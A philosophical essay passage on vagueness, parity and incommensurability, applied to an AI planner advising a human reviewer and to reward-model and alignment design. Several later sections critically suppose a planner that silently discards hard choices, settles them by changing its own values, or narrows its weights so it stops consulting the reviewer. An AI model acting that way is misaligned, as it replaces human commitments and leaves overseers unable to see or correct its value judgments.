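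Timothy Williamson argued that if several all-knowing, cooperative and equally cautious speakers judged a series of cases, they would all stop saying yes at the same point. If so, there is a boundary, and people don't know where it is. Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, considers a simpler version in which each speaker must say yes if and only if an object is a heap. If they all obey, either all of them say yes or none do. Dorr replies that if the object is a borderline heap, it is also unclear whether a speaker who says yes has obeyed. Two speakers with the same knowledge could therefore respond differently without either definitely breaking the rule.

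Hawthorne answers that God's "yes" would gradually change, woman by woman, until it was definitely no longer a yes, with no sharp point at which it stopped being one. Paganini (2012), in *God's Silence*, thinks a cooperative God would do better to say "It is indeterminate" in borderline cases. But the borderline region has blurred edges too. For some women there is nothing definite to say, not even that they are borderline cases, and there is no rule God could follow for when to stay silent. Paganini concludes that God could not be fully cooperative, and that his answers therefore cannot test the theory.

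The same theories give different answers about the young woman who grew up with the link and chose to keep it.

| Where the vagueness lies | What an all-knowing judge could say about her consent |
|---|---|
| In our knowledge | Yes or no, because "consent" has a hidden cutoff |
| In language | That usage doesn't settle it, unless even this is unclear |
| In the world | That there is no determinate fact about it |

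On the last view, as Trenton Merricks describes it in *Varieties of Vagueness*, the claim that she consents is neither true nor false, so even complete knowledge would not settle whether she does.

A planner that knew a hidden cutoff could give the reviewer a yes or no. But if the cutoff depended on how people use the word, she would be like Schoenfield's couple, who tried to settle a moral question with a survey of usage. On the hidden-cutoff theory, we are ignorant of the cutoff because the word's meaning could so easily have shifted. Domosławski (2024), in *The omniscient speaker puzzle*, discusses a problem for this theory in which an all-knowing speaker, Barney, knows how usage fixes the meaning of "rich" and devises a scheme to keep that meaning stable. If he succeeds, it is hard to see why other people would still not know the cutoff.

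### What a better-informed planner could supply

If the reviewer is ignorant of what will happen, the planner can help a great deal by predicting whether panic would spread through the link, collecting reports from people who have tried it, and looking for possibilities that nobody has listed. It could also have volunteers try the two ways of life in different orders to see whether the order changes their verdict. But it cannot prove that its list of possibilities is complete, or tell her whether to judge the linked world by her own wants or by those of the people who would live there.

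She may also be ignorant of how much closeness should count. If there is a correct weight, full information would include it, and the planner might know it. Yet no obvious experiment would reveal it, and the example of the 1,000 informed reviewers shows that experiencing both worlds might not reveal it either.

For vague words, the planner could list the sharpenings and work out what follows from each. If its report contains ten vague words with two sharpenings each, there are 1,024 combinations. No reviewer could work through them all, but the planner could. It might find that the scattered world wins on some combinations that use the strict definition of consent and none that use the lenient one. It could also tell the reviewer what each definition would protect people from. It could not discover which definition to adopt, because more information about how people now use "consent" would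 only confirm that they haven't settled its meaning.

If the worlds are incomparable or on a par, no information will produce a ranking of them. However, the planner could look for a third future and prove that it is better than both. Such a proof can be easy to check. Suppose a new plan scores 6 points more than the scattered world for closeness, 1 point less for freedom and 1.5 points less for variety. Each value may have any weight from 0.2 to 0.5, and the three weights must add up to 1. The plan does worst when closeness has the lowest possible weight (0.2) and variety the highest (0.5), which leaves 0.3 for freedom. Even then it leads by 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.75 = 0.15 points, so it is ahead under every permissible combination of weights.

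The reviewer could approve this plan without knowing why there is a range of weights, because the plan scores highest whether one set of weights is correct, all are ways of making a vague standard precise, or all are rationally permissible. But the proof depends on the limits of the range. If closeness could have a weight as low as 0.15, the least favourable weights would put the plan 0.2 points behind. The planner can calculate what follows from a range, but it can't calculate which weights are reasonable unless people first give it a standard of reasonableness.

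The planner also cannot make the reviewer's commitments for her. It might predict with near certainty that she will choose closeness after a week's thought. But this prediction is not a reason in favour of closeness, so it doesn't settle what she should do. She would still have to spend the week thinking, or decide that the prediction was good enough.

### Advice that she cannot check

The reviewer can check the proof about the three values by hand, but not most of what the planner might tell her. She can compare forecasts about the link with the results of a small trial, though a trial of a few years won't show what happens over a century. She can question volunteers herself, but if the planner chose them, she also needs to know whom it left out. If the planner's verdict is at a long distance in Yudkowsky's sense, she can't follow the argument for it.

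Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that an ideal adviser, your fully informed self, cannot reasonably want you to want something that it would be irrational for you to want. What you can rationally come to want depends on what the adviser can reliably convey to you. If the adviser knows that the linked world is wonderful but cannot get that knowledge across, it may not be reasonable for it to want you to approve that world. Yudkowsky similarly argues that someone helping a friend shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow a person's true wishes while that person protests. He thought that AI systems would need different precautions, partly because people are so prone to interfere in one another's lives.

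The reviewer could decide to trust the planner anyway, but how much its recommendation should change her confidence depends on how often it errs. Suppose she begins by thinking each world equally likely to be better, and the planner recommends the linked world. If the planner would recommend the linked world 90% of the time when that world is better and 10% of the time when it is worse, she should now be 90% confident that the linked world is better. If the second figure were 60% instead of 10%, she should be only 60% confident.

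To estimate these rates, she has to test the planner on questions whose answers she can find out. She can test its forecasts by waiting to see what happens, but she can't test its hard comparisons of value, because she has no correct answers to check them against. A good forecasting record shows that the planner has a lot of accurate information about the world, but the planner could still give closeness the wrong weight every time.

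The same difficulty arises if the planner reports that the two worlds are on a par and that further research would be pointless. The planner may be right, or it may have missed a consideration that would rank one world above the other. The reviewer can ask for the considerations on each side and look for others herself, but if she finds none, she may have missed something too.

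## AI systems designed to recognise hard choices

A planner that gives every option a single score can't represent two worlds as being on a par, because with any two numbers, either one is higher or they are equal. With a weight of 0.55 on closeness, such a planner ranks the scattered world first, and with a weight of 5/9 it scores the two worlds equally. No weight produces the result that neither world is better and they aren't equally good.

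Reporting a tie instead would be a mistake, because the linked world would then have to rank above the other once it got the better health service.

Developers tend to treat even ties as a nuisance. A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's answers so that training can favour the better ones. *IRPM* (2026) reports that one such model gave two answers the same score in 8.2% of comparisons on average, and removes many of these ties by averaging eight scores for each answer. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) leaves ties out of its main analysis of people's votes between chatbots, although the median tie rate was 21% among the most evenly matched pairs. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, does include questions with several equally valid answers, and checks that a model scores all of them above every wrong answer. But it has no questions where two answers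 are not equally good and neither is better.

### Goodman's limit

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Bryce Goodman argues that parity limits what AI can decide for us. Machine learning needs an objective function, which scores a system's results with a single number that training tries to raise or lower. Some researchers go further and accept Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", on which all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. Goodman accepts Chang's case for parity and concludes that no single number can represent what a person values in a hard choice, and that the reward hypothesis is therefore false.

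He makes a similar objection to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants machines to start out uncertain about human values and learn them by watching what people choose. If Alice picks apple pie over lemon sorbet, a system that assumes trichotomy will infer that she finds the pie at least as tasty. That inference is wrong if the two are on a par for her. Goodman adds that she may not have had a preference until she chose, in which case no record of her earlier choices could have revealed it.

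The argument works against a planner that searches for the world with the highest score, because its objective function represents the value of the options, but not against machine learning in general. Developers could train a system to label pairs of options "better", "worse", "equal" or "on a par", and use the objective function only to measure how many labels it got wrong. Training would then minimise a single number, but the system could still label two options "on a par".

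Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and has to be fair to men and women. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness for such systems. Goodman cites a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that three attractive requirements generally can't all be met: a given score should mean the same chance of being a good candidate for either sex, successful men and women should have the same average score, and so should unsuccessful men and women. Goodman concludes that some definitions of fairness are on a par, so only people can commit to one.

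The proof shows that the requirements conflict, but one of them could still matter more than the others. "Fair" may also be vague. Goodman calls fairness an "essentially contested concept" that has no single correct use, which sounds closer to vagueness than to parity. Whichever diagnosis is right, his practical point holds that someone has to choose a definition before the algorithm can apply it.

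### Asking a person to commit

Chang doesn't think AI should be limited to giving advice. In *Human in the Loop!*, she doubts that any government could enforce such a limit and points out that algorithms already choose the news people see and decide who gets a mortgage. People can already intervene by launching a weapon, cancelling a machine's decision or supplying the weights it uses. Chang also wants a machine to detect parity and then "halt its processing and await human input" (quoted in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang 2025). A person would then commit to one of the options.

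A machine might be able to predict that commitment. *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Cheng's account of a talk Chang gave in February 2025, reports that Chang accepts this but thinks human and machine values will still diverge unless the person actually commits. The Cherwell interviewer objected that a machine that couldn't recognise parity would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang answered by describing well-meaning parents who choose your career, your spouse and the city you live in. Even if none of their choices is bad, you end up as the person they wanted you to be. If she is right, developers couldn't detect the harm by checking whether the machine's choices turned out well.

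Chang now leads a project with the roboticist Nick Hawes to build such systems. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes it as a one-year project that uses simplified "toy" models and is funded by a British AI safety grant. One system, for recruitment, applies a hiring committee's criteria and flags any hard choice. The committee then says which values matter most, and its answer shapes both the decision and the algorithm's later behaviour. The team is also prototyping an app that checks whether a user's choice is hard, goes through the values at stake and asks what the user might commit to. The Faculty reports aims and prototypes but no results, so it is too early to say how reliably either system can tell parity from anything else.

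### Why optimisers miss hard choices

Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues in a paper presented at a 2026 conference on fairness and accountability in computing that AI systems built to find the best option cannot identify hard choices. He defines a hard choice as one where neither option is better and the two aren't equal, which covers both parity and incomparability. He treats ignorance as a separate problem.

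AI systems usually combine several criteria into a weighted sum. A self-driving car, for example, scores possible paths for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, adds up the weighted scores and takes the path with the highest total. Engineers tune the weights until the car drives reliably, and nobody claims that the weights express a considered view about how to share out risk. When the car compares two paths, either one scores higher or they tie.

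Other systems find a Pareto set, which contains every option for which any alternative that is better on one measure is worse on another. Wang's example is a simulation of hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers. The researchers identified the rules that another rule beat without any trade-off, and left policymakers to choose among the rest, which traded total deaths against equal access across regions. Wang does not object to this, but he points out that a Pareto set can contain easy choices as well as hard ones. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both be in the set, because only the second provides cake. The set can also contain exactly equal options. A shopper may be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, and both bundles can be in the set because each has more of one fruit.

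Likewise, the grim linked world, which scores 5 for closeness and 1 for freedom, would stay in the Pareto set beside the scattered world. *The Specification Trap* adds that a system with a Pareto set still has to act eventually. It must then use weights after all, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a person.

A developer can't identify a hard choice by measuring how unsure the system is. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers, so it is high for a 50/50 split and low for 90/10. As Wang says, entropy may be high because the options are equal or because the model lacks information.

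A language model can discuss at length why Lisbon and Barcelona are hard to choose between, but Wang thinks it is only playing the part of someone choosing, because it isn't weighing the traveller's objectives. This matters if we want a machine that faces hard choices as people do, but the reviewer needs only a correct label.

Wang doubts that developers could train a model to give correct labels. Records of behaviour rarely show why someone chose as they did, few people have the concept of incommensurability, and labels from a small group of experts wouldn't represent the public. He may be too pessimistic about ordinary people, since Nielsen and Rigotti's participants could distinguish "I don't know my ranking" from indifference. But the reviewer couldn't learn from that answer whether she has a ranking to discover.

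### What goes wrong

Wang describes three problems for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values. He calls the most important one the blockage problem. Suppose all ethics experts agreed on which values matter, and agreed with complete certainty that no precise set of weights for those values is correct. A system that needs precise weights could not follow their view. More agreement would not help, because the experts already agree. Only a theory that leaves no hard choices, such as pure utilitarianism, would escape the problem.

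In his untrustworthiness problem, Wang expects people to be wary of a machine that never finds a choice hard, just as we would think something was wrong with Sartre's student if he had felt no difficulty in choosing between his mother and the Free French. This seems the weakest of the three problems, because a machine can be trained to sound torn, and people might then trust it more without having any better reason to.

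The unreliability problem concerns what systems learn from human choices. Someone who chose Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after thinking. The recorded choice is the same in all three cases. If reviewers chose the linked world arbitrarily and the planner learned from this that closeness matters more than freedom, it would favour closeness in every later proposal.

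### A set of models that must agree

Wang's remedy builds on the idea of several permissible rankings, which Hájek and Rabinowicz compare to a jury whose members disagree. The system would contain many reward models, each with its own precise weights. If they all rank the same option higher, the system prefers it. If they all rank the options equally, it is indifferent. If their rankings differ, it reports a hard choice. Wang offers this as a concept and hasn't built it.

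Three models, with weights of 0.4, 0.55 and 0.7 on closeness, are enough to try it on the running example.

| Comparison | Model at 0.4 | Model at 0.55 | Model at 0.7 | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked or scattered | Scattered | Scattered | Linked | Hard |
| Improved linked or scattered | Scattered | Improved linked | Improved linked | Hard |
| Improved linked or linked | Improved linked | Improved linked | Improved linked | Improved linked is better |
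| Grim linked or scattered | Scattered | Scattered | Scattered | Scattered is better |

The remedy works well in this case. The better health service changes one model's answer, but the models still disagree, so the system produces the pattern that the small-improvement test is designed to detect. The system also ranks the scattered world above the grim linked one, which a Pareto set cannot do.

The system handles equality less well. If two models weight closeness and freedom differently, they can both rate two worlds as equal only when the worlds have the same closeness score and the same freedom score. Wang's shopper could therefore be indifferent between her two bundles of fruit only if every model valued an apple at exactly one and a half oranges, and then the models would agree about everything. The system separates hard choices from ties by making ties between different kinds of options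 almost impossible. That matters little for futures, where exact ties should be rare anyway, but it would matter for someone who doesn't mind which fruit she gets.

The results also depend on which models the developers include. With only the models at 0.4 and 0.55, the system would report that the scattered world is better than the linked one. Adding a model at 0.9 would make even the grim linked world hard to compare with the scattered world, because at that weight the grim linked world scores 4.6 and the scattered world 4.4. Developers could remove models at the edges of the range to reduce interruptions, or add some to look cautious. The reviewer has to ask who chose the range before she relies on a report that a choice is hard or easy.

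### Would disagreement show which kind is present?

The reviewer couldn't tell from the models' disagreement alone why the choice is hard, because the disagreement would look the same whether the weights were unknown, vague or all permissible. Wang distinguishes his remedy from robust optimisation, an engineering method for choosing well when the correct weights are unknown. He says that method assumes correct weights exist, while his remedy assumes there are none. This is a difference in what the developers believe about the weights, which the reviewer couldn't discover from the output.

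The system's next step should depend on whether the weights are guesses or are all permissible. If they are guesses, the system could average them and recommend the option that scores best, or look for more evidence. But it has no special reason to follow the average if all the weights are permissible.

A larger set of models could at least show where the disagreement starts, if the developers varied the forecasts, the definitions and the weights separately. For example, the linked world's freedom score was 3 on the strict definition of consent and 7 on the lenient one. On the lenient definition, the linked world wins by 7.4 to 6.4 at a weight of 0.4 and by 7.7 to 5.2 at 0.7, so all the models agree. On the strict definition, they split as before. The reviewer would learn that her difficulty depends on what "consent" means, and that the weights matter only if she takes the strict view. If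 the models split only when their forecasts differed, she would know to ask for better forecasts. If models with different weights still disagree when everything else is fixed, the system cannot show her whether a correct weight exists.

### Tests on language models

It would take fewer resources to ask one language model the same question many times and treat its varying answers as the jury. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that this would work. The researchers showed five models pairs of moral violations, such as an act of disloyalty and an act that causes physical harm, and told them to pick the worse one. Each model judged twelve sets of pairs, for a total of 60 sets.

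If a model's answers came from a jury whose members each had a consistent ranking, its probabilities would fit a mixture of such rankings. This was true of only 13 of the 60 sets. In 36 sets, the answers fitted a single ranking, though the model only had to follow that ranking at least half the time for each pair. Reversing the order of the two options changed the results in 26 of 30 cases. Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's answers over all its sets, which hid this disorder and made four of the five models seem to have an orderly ranking and to fit a mixture of rankings.

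The experimenters took each answer from the model's first word, before it could reason, so a model with time to think might do better. Even so, a split in one model's answers could come from the order in which the question listed the worlds, and a planner could be wrong to treat it as a sign of parity.

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models recognise when a question has no answer. Suppose someone likes pizza best, then sushi, then burgers, then salad. This ranking doesn't show whether she would prefer pizza with salad or sushi with burgers. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were given lists of 50 items and similar pairs of bundles. In at most 20% of cases, they said they couldn't decide. They almost always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when it contained only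 that item and the other bundle had about twenty. They usually didn't mention this assumption. When the models could write code, they put the same assumption into their programs.

Two of the models also answered questions about an item that was missing from the list, and they were far more likely to recognise that the answer was unknown. They seem to detect missing data more easily than a question that complete data leaves open. Offering "not enough information to decide" as an answer helped with some questions but also caused errors. In one task, it raised every model's score to 100% on pairs that the stated preferences left unranked, but Claude's score on the ranked pairs fell from 100% to 33%.

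These models are older than the best ones of late 2026. The test also doesn't measure parity, because the person with the food list may well prefer one of the meals, and the right answer is that we haven't been told enough. The result is still a warning for the reviewer, because a planner that behaved like these models would fill in a missing weight without notifying her.

Wang wrote that no study had shown that language models can identify options as incommensurable, and neither of these experiments shows it. Wasson and colleagues made the models choose, and Hosseini and colleagues didn't ask them to separate "equal", "unsure" and "neither". Researchers could offer all three answers, then improve one option slightly and ask again. A model that had answered "equal" should now prefer the improved option, while one that had answered "neither" could keep its answer. A model that had answered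 "unsure" should be able to name something that would help it decide. This would show whether the model uses the three answers consistently, but not whether it uses them correctly, because philosophers disagree about which comparisons belong under "neither".

### When there is no time to ask

Wang agrees with Goodman and Chang that AI systems overlook hard choices, but he thinks they defend the claim badly. Chang doesn't specify what kind of AI she means, and Goodman, who published before ChatGPT appeared, doesn't consider language models. Wang also says they don't explain why a machine must recognise hard choices when people have long been content with ordinary computer programs that can't. He objects to defining hard choices in terms of reasons, since in his view no AI system responds to reasons. He adds that they offer no constructive proposal.

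The complaint about ordinary programs is fair, and his own answer is that AI systems do more general work with less supervision. Chang can reply to the complaint about reasons that the machine need only detect when a *person's* reasons don't settle the choice, without responding to those reasons itself, just as a thermometer can measure heat without feeling it. The Parity Model project is at least an attempt at a constructive proposal.

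Wang's most practical objection is to having a machine always stop and ask when a choice is hard. Suppose a car chooses a path ten times a second, and one choice in a thousand is hard. The car would interrupt its driver every 100 seconds, often when there was no time to answer. The same problem arises in algorithmic trading and some military uses. Wang therefore thinks developers should focus on systems that make fewer and slower decisions.

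There is time for a person to consider the choice between the linked and scattered worlds, but the planner makes many fast choices before the reviewer sees a proposal. If it ranks thousands of candidate worlds with a weight of 0.55 and shows her only the best, it can eliminate the linked world for scoring 0.05 points below the scattered world, and she will never know there was a hard choice. The planner can't refer every such comparison to her. A planner that used Wang's set of models could keep every world except those that some other single world beats on every model, then show her a varied sample of the worlds it kept.

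If asking a person is impractical, the system could choose at random or resolve the hard choice itself. Wang uses "resolving" to mean coming to prefer one option through deliberation, as Sartre's student might by deciding what sort of person to be. He argues that current AI systems can't do this, because even a system that modifies its own objectives does so under learning rules that people designed. He leaves open whether developers should try to build systems that can. A system that resolved its own hard choices might be easier to hold accountable than one that chose at random, if machines can be accountable at all. But its objectives might drift away from ours, and they would be harder for people to trace.

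The case against seems stronger for the planner. If it settled the choice between the two worlds by coming to care more about closeness, it would judge every later proposal by a standard the reviewer never approved.

### Who may commit for everyone

Chang's proposal returns the choice to a person, which works well when the choice is about that person's own life. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* explains that resolving a conflict among one person's priorities means learning how she wants to reconcile them, while a group with conflicting priorities needs a rule for making the trade-offs fairly. No member can supply that rule just by consulting her own wishes.

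In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) apply Chang's idea of a hard choice to groups. They argue that such choices are political, because the people affected have different interests and unequal power. They also redefine a commitment as a pledge that developers make to the people affected about how a system will work, and that those people can hold them to. In their view, developers should find out where hard choices arise and give people a way to influence them, starting with what the system is for and who has a say in it, rather than choose on everyone's behalf. If people still object and no agreement is possible, not building the system should remain an option.

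This is a problem for the recruitment system, because when a hiring committee commits to one value, its answer also changes how the algorithm treats later applicants, who had no part in the commitment. The reviewer's commitments could affect later decisions in the same way. Suppose she approves the linked world because she has committed to closeness, and the planner responds by dropping every model with a weight below 0.6. The linked world now scores higher on all the remaining models, by 6.0 to 5.6 at the lowest weight. In later comparisons like this one, the planner would report a clear answer and stop asking her. A safer design would record her decision without narrowing the range of weights, unless the people affected had agreed to narrow it.

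Dobbe and colleagues ask whether people can leave a system without being harmed (exit) and whether they can change it from within (voice). Neither would be easy in the linked world. Leaving the link would be painful for someone who had grown up with it, and a person who criticised it would feel her neighbours' dismay as she spoke. In the scattered world, people could move to another society only if they knew it existed and it would take them in. A reviewer could make her approval conditional on changes that make exit or voice easier, such as a link that people can switch off or a guaranteed right to move between societies.

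Exit and voice don't settle which world to choose, and Dobbe and colleagues offer no rule for cases where people have been heard and still disagree. They acknowledge a conflict between including enough people to make a decision legitimate and reaching a decision at all. The conflict is worse when choosing between worlds, because most of the people bound by the choice haven't been born.
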